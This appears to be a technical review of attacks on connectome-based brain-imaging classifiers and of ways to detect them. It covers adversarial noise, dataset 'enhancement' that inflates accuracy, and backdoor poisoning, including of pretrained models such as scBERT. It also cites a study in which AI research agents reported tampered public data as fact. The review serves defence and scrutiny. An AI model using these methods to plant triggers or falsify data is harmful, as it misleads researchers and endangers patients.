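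| Size (ε) | All predictions flipped | Gliomas flipped | Meningiomas flipped | Flipped by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 33.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0% |

The last column shows that the network was stable under random noise and fragile only in particular directions. The difference between the tumours is a good reason to report patients and controls separately, since one diagnosis may be much easier to change into the other than the reverse.

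These percentages don't carry over to connectomes. Each scan had about 8.4 million intensity values, so FGSM could have up to 2,900 times the effect of random changes of the same size, compared with at most 189 times for a connectome with 35,778 edges. The sample also favoured the network, because the reported counts match the 420 scans it had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence, and less confident predictions would probably have been easier to flip.

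The difference between connectomes from two scans of the same person is a useful yardstick for the size of an alteration, and it can also serve as a stricter control than artificial noise. The tester can rescale this difference to the same size as the attack and add it to another person's connectome. If the model withstands this change but not the targeted one, ordinary scan-to-scan variation can't explain the failure.

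### What happened to connectome models

For functional connectomes, the main evidence comes from the part of *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* that covers adversarial noise. This part evaluated existing attack methods rather than new ones designed for brain data. According to Wu and colleagues, very minor changes were enough to reduce classification accuracy to 0% in models of healthy populations. The original study found that the changes did not affect other downstream analyses.

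An accuracy of 0% means that the perturbation pushed each person's prediction towards the wrong class. Noise that only destroyed the information would leave a balanced two-class model near 50%, because guesses are right half the time. The result fits the linear calculation above, in which a model with modest accuracy falls to almost zero within the limit set by r = 0.99. Models of psychiatric diagnoses might fall even faster because their signal is usually weaker, though this is an inference from the formula. The study's code record has a folder with details of the experiments, which other groups can use as a starting point for testing their own models.

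The evidence for structural connectomes comes from *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, which trained models to classify sex using data from 309 adults and 135 participants aged 8 to 20, then attacked the predictions for the younger group with FGSM. It compared a simple graph network, a residual graph network with shortcuts that carry information past some layers, and an ordinary neural network that doesn't use the graph.

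| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy when trained on adults only | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple graph network | 38,900 | 79.3% | 60.7% | Most robust |
| Ordinary neural network | 73.7 million | 72.6% | 53.9% | Second |
| Residual graph network | 4.8 million | 83.0% | 75.0% | Least robust; below 40% at ε of 0.0005 or more |

The perturbations ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001. The residual network scored below 40% on altered data, worse than always answering "female", which would have been correct for 56% of the younger group. On unaltered data, it made 112 correct classifications out of 135, compared with 107 for the simple network. Choosing between the two models on that accuracy alone would have favoured the residual network for five more correct answers, despite its much lower robustness.

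The study attributes the residual network's weakness partly to its complexity and partly to overfitting to noise in the training set. If complexity is measured by the number of parameters, it can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary network had 15 times as many and was still more robust. The residual network was also by far the best at classifying young people after training only on adults. Performing well on a new population is evidently a separate ability from resisting targeted changes, so external validation doesn't test whether a model can resist them.

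An important limitation of this experiment is that it altered only the node features, the numbers that initially describe each region, and not the connections between regions. Altering a real structural connectome would change those connections, which the network uses to mix information between regions. The sizes of the alterations are also in the units of the node features, so 0.0005 isn't comparable with a change of 0.0005 in a correlation. And since FGSM takes only one step, an iterated attack could have shown all three networks to be less robust, and perhaps changed their ranking.

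### How a test gives false reassurance

Testing a model only with random noise is a mistake because it shows how noisy scans affect the model but not how targeted changes do. *Hierarchical sparse spatiotemporal graph neural network for brain graph classification* reports that the accuracy of its autism and ADHD model generally declined as Gaussian noise increased but stayed high at some settings, and describes the model as highly robust on this basis.

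Running more attacks doesn't help if they all fail for the same reason. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. Sabre's developers had tried five types of attack, but they had not compared them with random noise of the same size and had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

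A few simple checks catch many such errors:

- An iterated attack should do at least as much damage as a single step.
- A targeted change should do more damage than random noise of the same size.
- Accuracy should reach zero if the perturbation is large enough.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as one that uses a substitute.

If any of these fails, the most likely cause is a bug or a vanishing gradient, and the tester should fix the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

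The apparent strength of an attack can also depend on which people are tested and how the data are split. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran seven attacks on graph neural networks in more than 453,000 experiments. The models classified individual nodes within one large network, such as papers in a citation network, rather than whole brains. They found that how the targets were chosen and how the attacked model was trained could completely distort an attack's apparent strength. To address this, they tuned each model properly, averaged results over five random splits with three runs each, and included both easy and hard targets. The equivalent for a connectome model is to test everyone in the held-out data, not only the people it classifies with confidence.

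Ngo and colleagues also included a crude attack that uses no gradients and chooses which links to change from simple properties of the nodes. On an undefended network classifying papers in the Cora citation dataset, changing one link with the crude attack caused 13.2% of the targets to be misclassified, compared with 32.1% for the best gradient-based attack. Against a defended network on another dataset, CiteSeer, the crude attack and the best sophisticated ones all reached 4.67%. When elaborate attacks do no better than a crude one, the defence may be good or the attacks may be failing, and the error rate alone doesn't show which. A crude attack for connectomes could shift every patient's edges towards the control-group average. It requires no access to the model, so it would also show how much damage an unsophisticated attacker could do.

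### Adversarial training and what it costs

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the modeller attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. In place of the ordinary average error, training minimises

average over people of max L(x + δ, y), with δ no larger than ε.

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers y · f(x) by an amount proportional to the size of the weights. Adversarial training therefore regularises a linear model in a way closely related to the penalties connectome researchers already use. It may help, but a well-tuned penalty might provide some of the same benefit.

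Neural networks need the full procedure. McClure and colleagues tried it on brain activation maps from 965 people in HCP, training networks to recognise which of seven tasks a person was doing. The perturbations averaged about 10% of a standard deviation per voxel. Accuracy on 95 held-out people was 98.07% with adversarial training, 98.39% with ordinary training and 98.88% with random noise added during training, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

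So adversarial training can cause almost no loss of accuracy, but this was an unusually easy problem. Even a linear model had 97.43% accuracy, and a network can do without fragile patterns when strong ones are available. The researchers also used adversarial training to make the network's decisions easier to interpret, which it did, but they didn't test whether the network resisted attack.

The loss of accuracy was larger in Mouton, Rabe and colleagues' *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which covered five sets of medical images. They trained networks with TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against consistency between unaltered and attacked ones. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell by 2 to 12 points, but the networks kept 57% to 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, compared with 0.04% or less for networks with ordinary training.

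Mouton and colleagues also showed where the lost accuracy comes from. They altered training images slightly so that a network mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, relabelled the images with those wrong classes, and trained a new network on them. To a specialist, the new training set would look mislabelled. Yet the new network classified unaltered tissue images with 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the subtle patterns that the alterations had introduced. Those patterns are fragile but predictive, so a model that learns to ignore them loses useful information.

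Connectomes probably resemble this second case more than the first. Their predictive signal is weak and spread over much of the brain, so training a model to ignore small changes across many edges could remove much of the signal it uses. If a model's predictions correlate with observed scores at 0.2, even a modest loss could make it useless.

Adversarial training may have a compensating benefit when the data change for ordinary reasons. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise and altered their contrast, it raised accuracy from 25% to 46% on the tissue images and from 28% to 61% on retinal scans. It helped on every dataset except the pneumonia one. However, artificial corruptions of small two-dimensional images are a poor stand-in for moving to a new hospital, and the residual graph network is a counterexample to any general rule that more robust models cope better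 with new data.

There is little direct evidence for functional connectomes. *Extraction of Hierarchical Functional Connectivity Components in human brain using Adversarial Learning* (2021) added a constant equal to 10% of the data's standard deviation to every entry during training, to find brain networks that remain stable across scanners. The later *Learning Robust Hierarchical Patterns of Human Brain across Many fMRI Studies* credits this approach with making the components more reproducible. But the method didn't search for the most damaging perturbation, so it offers no assurance against an attacker who does.

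A modeller who wants to try adversarial training should train at several values of ε and plot the accuracy curve for each. The tests should include attacks that differ from the one used in training and attacks larger than the training limit, since a model may resist only the attack it was trained on.

### From edges back to the scanner

All these experiments altered connectomes after the fMRI data had been processed. Someone who can change only the raw scan has to produce the desired edges indirectly, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect that this may work less well.

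The arithmetic suggests that an attack on the regions' time series is nevertheless feasible. Let zᵢ(t) be the standardised signal of region i at time t, and T the number of time points. The correlation between regions i and j is the average of zᵢ(t)zⱼ(t) over time. Leaving aside the Fisher transform and restandardisation, the slope of a linear model's score with respect to zᵢ(t) is

(1/T) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ(t), summed over all other regions j.

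The attacker raises the score by mixing a little of the other regions' signals into region i, in proportion to the model's weights, and lowers it by subtracting the same mixture. The resulting connectome is automatically a possible one because it is computed from actual time series.

Cleaning might not remove this change either. The added signal is made of signals that have already been through filtering and regression, so repeating those steps should leave most of it intact. An attacker could add it equally to every voxel in a region, and averaging would preserve it. Motion correction, alignment to the atlas and changes in the estimated nuisance signals could still weaken the attack. This prediction comes from the formulas and needs testing on real scans.

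Work on image reconstruction shows how an attacker might intervene earlier, by altering the raw measurements (k-space data) that the scanner's software turns into an image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) uses an iterated form of FGSM to insert false detail into one part of an image. Each step reduces both the difference between that region and the desired false version and any change elsewhere in the image. To alter a connectome this way, an attacker would have to control hundreds of successive brain images and compute the gradient through every processing step.

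*Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks* shows that numerical errors in processing software can change a model's accuracy. A tester who alters scans should therefore also process the unaltered scans several times, with the same software and small numerical variations, and attribute to the attack only the accuracy lost beyond what those variations cause.

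## Checking whether a dataset has been altered to inflate accuracy

An enhancement attack plants a pattern in the dataset that makes a model look more accurate than it is, whereas adversarial noise makes a model fail. Cross-validation can't detect the planted pattern because it is in the test folds as well as the training data.

### Planting a pattern

The enhancement half of *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* concerned models that predict a score. Its method adds a weak pattern to every connectome, with a strength that follows the person's score. In the simplest form,

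x′ᵢ = xᵢ + c yᵢ v,

where yᵢ is person i's standardised score, v is one fixed pattern of edges and c is a small constant. Someone with a high memory score gets a little more of v, and someone with a low score gets a little less. A model trained on part of the altered data learns v, which then predicts the scores of everyone else in the dataset.

Prediction became almost perfect, even though the altered data again correlated at 0.99 with the originals. Other downstream analyses were unaffected, so a reviewer who repeated them would have seen no sign of the manipulation.

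The study's code record includes a minimal version for trying enhancement on one's own data. A reviewer can use it to make a copy of a dataset with a known alteration, then test whether a proposed check detects the change.

### From scores to diagnoses

That method doesn't extend to diagnoses, so Rosenblatt and colleagues used a trained model to choose the direction of the change. They split the dataset into folds and, for each fold, trained a classifier on the others and shifted each held-out person's edges a small step towards the correct diagnosis. Models trained on different folds have similar weights, so the edges of people with the same diagnosis all shift in nearly the same direction.

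They then evaluated the altered dataset as an outside researcher would, training new models with nested cross-validation and reselecting the regularisation strength for the two linear models.

| Dataset and task | Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA CNP, four diagnostic groups, 245 people | SVM, logistic regression and a small neural network | about 50% | about 99% |
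| UCLA CNP, same task | BrainNetCNN, a neural network designed for connectomes | 41.1% | 79.3% |
| PNC, self-reported sex, 1,126 people | SVM | 79.4% | 100% |
| PNC, same task | Logistic regression | 79.1% | 100% |
| PNC, same task | Small neural network | 76.5% | 99.9% |

Always answering "no diagnosis" would achieve 47.8% accuracy. BrainNetCNN scored below that before the alteration, so the alteration made a useless model look impressive. The PNC results show that enhancement can also exaggerate a real effect.

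Enhancement can also favour one method over another. The models had performed equally well on the UCLA data, but Rosenblatt and colleagues altered it so that the small neural network beat the linear models by up to 17 percentage points. The original and altered data again had a correlation of 0.99. One alteration made BrainNetCNN beat the small network by 33 points (85.4% to 52.3% accuracy), and another made it lose by 19 (80.2% to 99.3%). A new model's lead on a single laboratory's dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model is better until somebody compares the same methods on data from elsewhere.

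The size of the alteration controls how much accuracy improves, so an inflated result may look ordinary. Models that predict cognition from unaltered data usually reach correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, so a false increase from 0.1 to 0.35 would not stand out. Implausibly high accuracy is a good reason to check a dataset, but datasets that yield ordinary accuracy need checking too.

### A shift too small to find edge by edge

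A hypothetical example shows how the pattern can escape notice. A dataset has 125 patients and 125 controls, each with 35,778 edges. The edges vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and carry no information about the diagnosis. Somebody then shifts each edge by 0.02 in one direction for patients and in the opposite direction for controls, so that the group averages differ by 0.04 standard deviations.

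For any single edge, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/125 + 1/125), or about 0.13. The planted difference is less than a third of that, so no edge would stand out.

A very simple classifier can still find the pattern. It uses the difference between the two group averages as its weights and assigns a new person to whichever side of the midpoint their score falls on. For p edges, a difference of d standard deviations and n training participants in equal groups, its accuracy is approximately

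Φ(√p · d² / (2√(d² + 4/n))),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution and 4/n is the sampling noise in each weight. With p = 35,778, d = 0.04 and n = 250, this gives Φ(1.14), or about 87%, for new people whose data somebody has altered in the same way. For people with unaltered data, accuracy is 50%.

| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | Difference in standard errors | Edges with p < 0.05 | Accuracy on new people with the same alteration |
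|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 5.1% | 53% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 5.3% | 62% |
| 0.04 | 0.32 | 6.2% | 87% |
| 0.06 | 0.47 | 7.6% | 99% |

Based on the third column, one could test all the edges together. At a difference of 0.04, about 2,200 edges would pass p < 0.05, compared with about 1,790 by chance. If the edges were independent, that excess would be far too large to attribute to chance, but it would show only that the groups differ. Counting significant edges cannot distinguish a planted difference from a real one, because an illness that slightly affected many connections would produce the same excess.

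If edges vary as much between people as within one brain, data altered this way has a correlation of about 0.9998 with the original. A correlation of 0.99, as in the published experiments, allows changes seven times as large.

Assuming independent edges may make the attack look easier than it is. If the same total variation were spread evenly along 100 directions, and the planted pattern lay within them, even a classifier with ideal weights would reach only 58% accuracy. Real connectomes probably fall between these cases, and the published experiments are better evidence of what an attacker can achieve with real data than the formula is.

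### Fabrication in imaging research, and the tools for finding it

No enhancement attack in a connectome study is publicly known so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary peer review would probably have missed one.

A survey in a neighbouring field suggests that some researchers have a motive to falsify data. Kwee, Pavel and Kwee (2025) surveyed authors from three journals for *Image fraud in nuclear medicine research*. Of the 284 who responded, 13.7% admitted falsifying medical images in the previous five years, and 38.7% had witnessed colleagues doing so. Only 10% of the invited authors responded, so the true rate could be quite different. Even if none of the others had falsified anything, the 39 or so who admitted it would be 1.4% of everyone invited. The survey covered images, which take less skill to falsify than connectome data, where the changes to thousands of edges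 have to be computed.

Existing forensic tools are poorly suited to connectomes. *Rescind* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 3.8% of biomedical papers contain tampered images, and it trains a detector on microscopy, gels, photographs and cell-sorting plots. The detector marks the manipulated part of a picture and the part that served as its source. An enhanced connectome has no such parts because the change is spread over the whole table.

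Statistical tools look for unusual patterns in a dataset's numbers. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, reviewed the tools available in psychology and found them rigorous but impractical, with requirements that many datasets don't meet. These tools work best when the data are invented. Gordon, Samii and Su (2025), in *Data-NoMAD*, describe a retracted political science paper in which auditors found that the distribution of baseline scores was nearly identical to that of an older survey. An enhanced connectome is a real scan with a small addition, so it keeps most of the irregularities that invented data lack.

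Gordon and colleagues also warn about false accusations, which can permanently damage an honest researcher's reputation. The first response to a failed check on a connectome dataset should therefore be to request more data, not to make an allegation.

### What rerunning the analysis can and cannot find

Different checks detect changes made at different stages of the work.

| What somebody changed | Rerunning shared code | Checking eigenvalues and rank | Recomputing connectomes from raw scans | Testing on independent data |
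|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of the processed connectomes | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, but not the cause |
| Time series of the regions | No | No | Yes | Yes, but not the cause |
| Raw scans | No | No | No | Yes, but not the cause |
| Diagnoses or scores | No | No | No | Yes, but not the cause |

Rerunning shared code is a good way to find programming errors, but it simply reproduces an enhanced result.

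Switching to another type of model doesn't help much either, since the alterations made by Rosenblatt and colleagues transferred between models.

A permutation test has the same limitation. It shuffles the diagnoses many times, retrains the model each time, and measures how often the shuffled labels give accuracy as high as the real ones. The planted pattern follows the real labels, so shuffling destroys the match and the published result looks highly significant. The test correctly detects an association between edges and diagnoses, but it doesn't show how that association arose.

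### Recomputing connectomes from the raw scans

The most direct check is to reprocess the raw scans and compare the results with the released connectomes. This can detect any change made after the scans, whether to the edges or the time series.

The two versions won't match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Software versions differ, and the tiny numerical errors in *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks* were enough to change a model's accuracy. Comparing only the accuracy of the two versions is therefore unreliable. A better approach is to subtract the recomputed connectome from the released one for each person,

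Dᵢ = released connectomeᵢ − recomputed connectomeᵢ,

and test whether these differences predict the outcome. Differences caused by software should have nothing to do with who is a patient, whereas an enhancement attack leaves differences that depend on the diagnosis.

The subtraction makes the pattern easier to detect by removing the natural variation between people that hid it. If recomputation adds noise of 0.02 standard deviations to each edge in the constructed example, the standard error of the difference between the groups falls from 0.13 to 0.0025. The planted difference of 0.04 is then 16 standard errors on every edge. With only five patients and five controls, it would still be about three standard errors.

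A journal might therefore not need to reprocess a whole study. After the authors submit their connectomes, it could choose ten or twenty participants at random and ask for their raw scans and the exact processing settings. It would need more participants if the recomputed connectomes were noisier. This procedure follows from the arithmetic, but no published study appears to have tried it on an enhanced dataset.

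Innocent differences can also correlate with diagnosis. If the laboratory processed its patients with an older software version than its controls, or if patients moved more and the two pipelines handle movement differently, Dᵢ could predict the diagnosis even though nobody manipulated the data. The reviewer should rule out these explanations before suspecting an attack.

Recomputation can't detect changes to the raw scans or verify the diagnoses. It also requires access to the scans, which a hospital may be unable to share for privacy reasons.

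### Checking eigenvalues and rank

When raw scans are unavailable, the connectomes themselves can sometimes reveal an alteration, because correlations constrain one another. Standardise the time series of m regions to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over T time points, and stack them as the rows of a table Z. Before the Fisher transform, the connectome is

C = ZZᵀ / T.

Like any real correlation table, C has no negative eigenvalues, since

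aᵀCa = ‖Zᵀa‖² / T ≥ 0

for any list a of weights on the regions.

The rank of C, its number of non-zero eigenvalues, can't exceed the number of regions m. It also can't exceed T − 1, because each row of Z sums to zero. Removing q independent nuisance signals by regression lowers this second limit to T − 1 − q.

*Geodesic distance on optimally regularized functional connectomes uncovers individual fingerprints* (Abbas, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the basic rank rule and the number of recordings in each type of HCP scan. Applying the rule to the 268 regions of the Shen atlas shows how many eigenvalues must be exactly zero. The last column assumes that 27 nuisance signals (24 motion terms and three average signals) were regressed out.

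| HCP scan | Recordings | Minimum zero eigenvalues | Minimum after nuisance regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion task | 166 | 103 | 130 |
| Relational task | 222 | 47 | 74 |
| Gambling task | 243 | 26 | 53 |
| Social task | 264 | 5 | 32 |
| Motor task | 274 | 0 | 22 |
| Language task | 306 | 0 | 0 |
| Working-memory task | 395 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest | 1,190 | 0 | 0 |

Changing edges one by one disturbs these zeros. Suppose that an edge typically has a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, so that the constructed example moves each person's edges by 0.004. If the signs of the changes vary irregularly from edge to edge, the 103 zero eigenvalues of an emotion-task scan would spread out over a range of roughly

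±2 × 0.004 × √103 ≈ ±0.08.

The alteration would make about half of the zero eigenvalues negative, which is impossible for a real correlation table, and would raise the rank from at most 165 to 268. Rounding correlations to four decimal places also shifts the zero eigenvalues, but only by about 0.0006. An alteration that is invisible on any single edge could therefore show up clearly in one person's connectome. A smoother pattern of alteration would spread the eigenvalues less.

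To run the check, a reviewer needs the complete connectomes, the number of usable time points for each person and a description of the processing. The reviewer reverses the Fisher transform, sets the diagonal to 1 and computes the eigenvalues. This is impossible if the authors removed any edges before sharing the data.

Alterations are harder to detect in long scans. For 268 unrelated noise signals with 1,190 independent time points, the smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.28. The same alteration would lower it by at most about 0.13, so it would stay positive and the altered table would pass. Real scans have smaller eigenvalues because neighbouring time points are similar and regions share signals, so the check might still work on some of them. A finer atlas also helps. Abbas and colleagues found that connectomes with 374 regions always had some zero eigenvalues, even for resting scans with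 1,190 time points, whereas connectomes with 164 regions had none when they used whole scans. *Alpha-Z divergence unveils further distinct phenotypic traits of human brain connectivity fingerprint* (2025) also notes that zeros become more likely as the number of regions approaches the number of time points.

Honest processing can produce the same warning signs:

- **Too few time points.** *The Effect of Choice of Metric and Scan Length on Reliability* (2026) reports that some of its whole-brain correlation tables, with over 64,000 pairs of regions, were not positive definite, meaning that not all their eigenvalues were above zero. Zeros are normal in short scans, and only clearly negative values should worry a reviewer.
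- **Regularisation.** Some researchers add a constant to the diagonal to remove the zeros, which the reviewer undoes by resetting the diagonal to 1. Others shrink all correlations towards zero by the same factor, which turns every zero eigenvalue into the same positive number. Edge-by-edge alteration scatters the eigenvalues instead.
- **Averaging.** The average of two connectomes from different scans can have up to twice the rank of either, so a dataset that combines two emotion-task scans per person may have no zeros left.
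- **Site correction.** *Analysis of functional connectivity changes from childhood to old age* corrected each Fisher-transformed edge separately for differences between scanning sites, then standardised it across people. The results are no longer correlations, so the check needs the connectomes from before this step.
- **Thresholding.** *Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* (2026) found that setting the weaker half of a table's correlations to zero typically creates negative eigenvalues.

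A reviewer should therefore compare the suspect connectomes with others that went through the same processing, rather than apply a universal cut-off.

Passing the check is only weak evidence that a dataset is unaltered. *Graph-Based Correlation Matrix Generation* reports that changing individual entries almost always makes a correlation table invalid, but that risk analysts in finance have standard methods for keeping such tables valid. A simple repair can still leave a suspicious rank. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero leaves about half of the scattered ones positive, which would give the emotion-task table a rank of about 217, when it should be at most 165. A table computed from altered time series, however, is always valid.

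No published study appears to have tested the eigenvalue or rank check against an enhancement attack. Researchers could easily do this, since the attack code and several suitable datasets are available. Until somebody does, a clearly negative eigenvalue or an impossible rank is a reason to ask for the raw scans and the processing code.

### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record lets readers trace later changes to a dataset instead of inferring them. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest DataLad, version-control software that keeps a history of a dataset's files. With it, a reader can find edits made to the connectomes after the history begins.

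The history can't reveal edits made before it begins, so it should start at collection. Gordon and colleagues built Data-NoMAD to do this for survey data. When a researcher first downloads the responses from the survey platform, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the data in each column. Changing even one answer produces a different hash. The software stores the hashes, and anyone can later compare them with the published dataset to see which columns somebody has added, deleted or altered.

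Hashing columns separately also allows legitimate changes. A researcher can delete the column of names to protect participants, and the remaining columns still match. The software can't detect answers that somebody changed on the platform before the download, or false answers that an accomplice entered.

An equivalent for brain imaging would hash each scan as it leaves the scanner and store the hashes with someone outside the research team. The image data and the patient details would need separate hashes, so that removing a name would not make the scan look altered. The list of diagnoses and scores needs the same protection, because it is much easier to change than a scan. In Gordon and colleagues' invented survey of 100 people, changing four answers lowered the p-value from 0.26 to 0.047, and deleting seven people instead lowered it to 0.038.

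A matching hash proves only that two files are identical. Connectomes are computed from scans in many steps, so a reviewer who has authentic scans still has to recompute the connectomes to know that nobody altered them along the way.

Provenance also matters for copies of open datasets. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, altered public datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and self-driving car safety, and placed them where AI research agents could find them. They asked three widely used agents ordinary research questions that didn't mention any dataset. In 49.6% of 450 runs, the agent reported the false finding without a caveat, and agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

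Gyevnár and colleagues then told the agents to audit each dataset's origin by looking for papers that cite it, comparing it with related datasets, checking for statistical anomalies and considering whether somebody had tampered with it. With these instructions, no run ended with an unqualified false conclusion. Agents detected the manipulation in 77% of runs but still used the altered data in 40%.

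None of these datasets contained brain scans, and the alterations were cruder than those in an enhancement attack. The two best warning signs were simple anomalies, such as impossible values or unnaturally uniform distributions, and disagreement with related datasets. A subtly altered connectome might not have such anomalies, so checking for disagreement with related datasets is more promising. Anyone who downloads a re-released copy of ABCD or HCP should at least compare it with the official version.

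### Testing on independent data

Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest replication in an independent dataset as an alternative when the provenance record is unreliable. The reviewer trains the model on the suspect data and tests it on new people, where the authors had no part in the scanning, diagnosis or data processing. In the constructed example, accuracy falls from 87% to 50% because the new people's data lack the planted pattern. Training on the independent data and testing on the suspect data also gives 50%, because the model never learns the pattern.

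Testing on independent data is the only check in the table that works wherever the change entered the original data. It can't identify why a model fails, since models built on unaltered data also lose accuracy when the scanner or the population changes. It can still protect patients, because a model that fails the test is unsuitable for them whatever the reason.

The authors should not know in advance which independent dataset the reviewer will use. *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (2023), the first version of Rosenblatt and colleagues' study, altered only the training data and still raised accuracy on an unaltered second dataset. This is possible because a connectome has far more edges than the test set has participants, so many different sets of weights will happen to classify the test set correctly, and changes to the training data can push the model towards one of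 them. The effect was smaller when the second dataset contained more people. The later version of the study leaves this experiment out, so the result should count for less than the main results, but keeping the choice of test dataset secret takes little effort.

The test also needs enough people, and how many depends on the claim. Fifty people are plenty to distinguish a claimed accuracy of 87% from guessing, because the standard error is about seven percentage points. But fifty are too few to check a claimed correlation of 0.3. If the model's correlation on those 50 people were only 0.05, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.23 to 0.32, which still includes 0.3. A reviewer would need roughly 150 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.1 from the claimed 0.3.

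## Checking training data for planted patterns

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples that all have the same diagnosis. The model learns to associate the trigger with that diagnosis. Adding the trigger to a patient's connectome later makes the model predict that diagnosis.

Adversarial noise lowers measured accuracy and an enhancement attack raises it, but a backdoor barely changes it because ordinary test cases don't contain the trigger. Even if one test case in 1,000 contained the trigger and the model got all of those cases wrong, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. External validation works well against enhanced datasets, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor, because scans from other sites don't contain the trigger either and the model's predictions for them are normal.

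The attacker chooses the trigger before training and never needs to see the model's weights. They need access to some of the training data and, later, to the connectome of the patient whose result they want to change. A hospital that contributes to a pooled dataset and then uses the resulting model has both kinds of access.

### Evidence from connectomes and other biological data

In *Data Poisoning Attack and Defenses in Connectome-Based Predictive Models*, Rosenblatt and Scheinost (2022) altered part of the training data from ABCD to plant a backdoor, intended to make the model misclassify a specific subset of test cases without affecting the rest. They also tested two defences, leave-one-site-out ensemble detection and randomized discretization. Both reduced the backdoor's effect, but neither fully prevented it.

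This evidence is very limited because it comes from one workshop paper using one dataset of children. The paper appears to be the only published test of a backdoor in connectome-based models, and it can't establish how well either defence would work with another dataset, model or trigger.

Work on other biological data shows more clearly how hard a backdoor can be to notice. *Unveiling potential threats* attacked large models pretrained on the gene activity of single cells. In GeneFormer, the backdoor lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 0.862 to 0.857, while the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label every time. In scBERT, accuracy on unaltered data rose from 0.966 to 0.968.

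The closest evidence from brain recordings comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. *Active Poisoning* (2024) altered 5% of the training data for a neural network called EEGNet. On one dataset, the trigger succeeded 83.2% of the time when the attacker randomly chose which recordings to alter, and 94.3% when the attacker chose them strategically. The triggers had almost no effect on most models trained on unaltered data.

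*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) found that preprocessing did not remove the backdoor. A traditional model that ended in logistic regression seemed more resilient than the others, but it first reduced each recording to a few features. Its resilience may not carry over to connectome models, which are also mostly linear but may use tens of thousands of edges.

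### How few people an attacker has to alter

*Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) surveys backdoors in graph neural networks. The trigger can be a small subgraph, which in a connectome would be a set of connections among a few regions. A fixed subgraph is easier to detect than one the attacker tailors to each input. Many attacks also change the labels of the altered cases, but "clean-label" attacks don't. In a clean-label attack on a connectome dataset, an attacker could add the trigger only to the connectomes of true controls, so checking the diagnoses would not reveal the attack.

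A simplified linear model shows how this works. Let patients have the value −1 and controls +1, in equal numbers. The attacker adds a trigger of length τ to a share q of the training participants, all of them controls. Let s be the standard deviation of unaltered connectomes along the trigger's direction. If the model fits that direction separately from the others, with no ridge penalty, adding the trigger to a new connectome raises its score by

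kq / (1 + kq(1 − q)), where k = τ² / s².

The trigger therefore works best in a direction in which real connectomes barely vary.

Suppose edges vary independently between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, so s is also 0.2. A trigger of length 2 changes each edge by about 0.011, as in the earlier worked example, and gives k = 100. Suppose also that the model is 63% accurate and that its scores average −0.1 for patients and 0.1 for controls, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group.

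| Training participants with the trigger | Rise in score when the trigger is present | Patients with the trigger classified as controls | Accuracy on people without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 37% | 63.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 49% | 63.1% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 90% | 62.9% |
| 2.4% | 0.72 | 97% | 62.7% |

The last row is roughly what one of 21 equally sized sites could do by altering the data of all its controls. A larger trigger requires altering fewer people's data. At the largest size that a correlation of 0.99 allows, altering the data of about nine people in 10,000 would raise the score by 0.5.

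Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue that an attack's success depends on the number of altered samples, not their share of the dataset. From 41 security studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 samples are typically enough, with success rates of 60% or more. Under the linear formula, however, the share does matter. With the trigger of length 2, altering 250 people out of 10,000 would be very effective, but 250 out of a million would raise the score by only 0.02. Their evidence comes largely from neural networks trained on images and text, so it may not apply to a ridge regression. The difference hardly matters for a dataset the size of ABCD, because an average site contributes about 500 children, enough for an effective attack by either account.

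### Leaving out one site at a time

Leave-one-site-out ensemble detection assumes that the altered data came from one site. With 21 sites, it would work like this:

1. Train 21 models, each on the data from 20 sites.
2. Run every new connectome through all 21 models.
3. Flag the connectome if one model disagrees with the rest, and note which site that model didn't train on.

If one site planted the trigger, the 20 models trained on that site's data have learned it. The one model trained without that data hasn't, so it still gives the patient an ordinary prediction.

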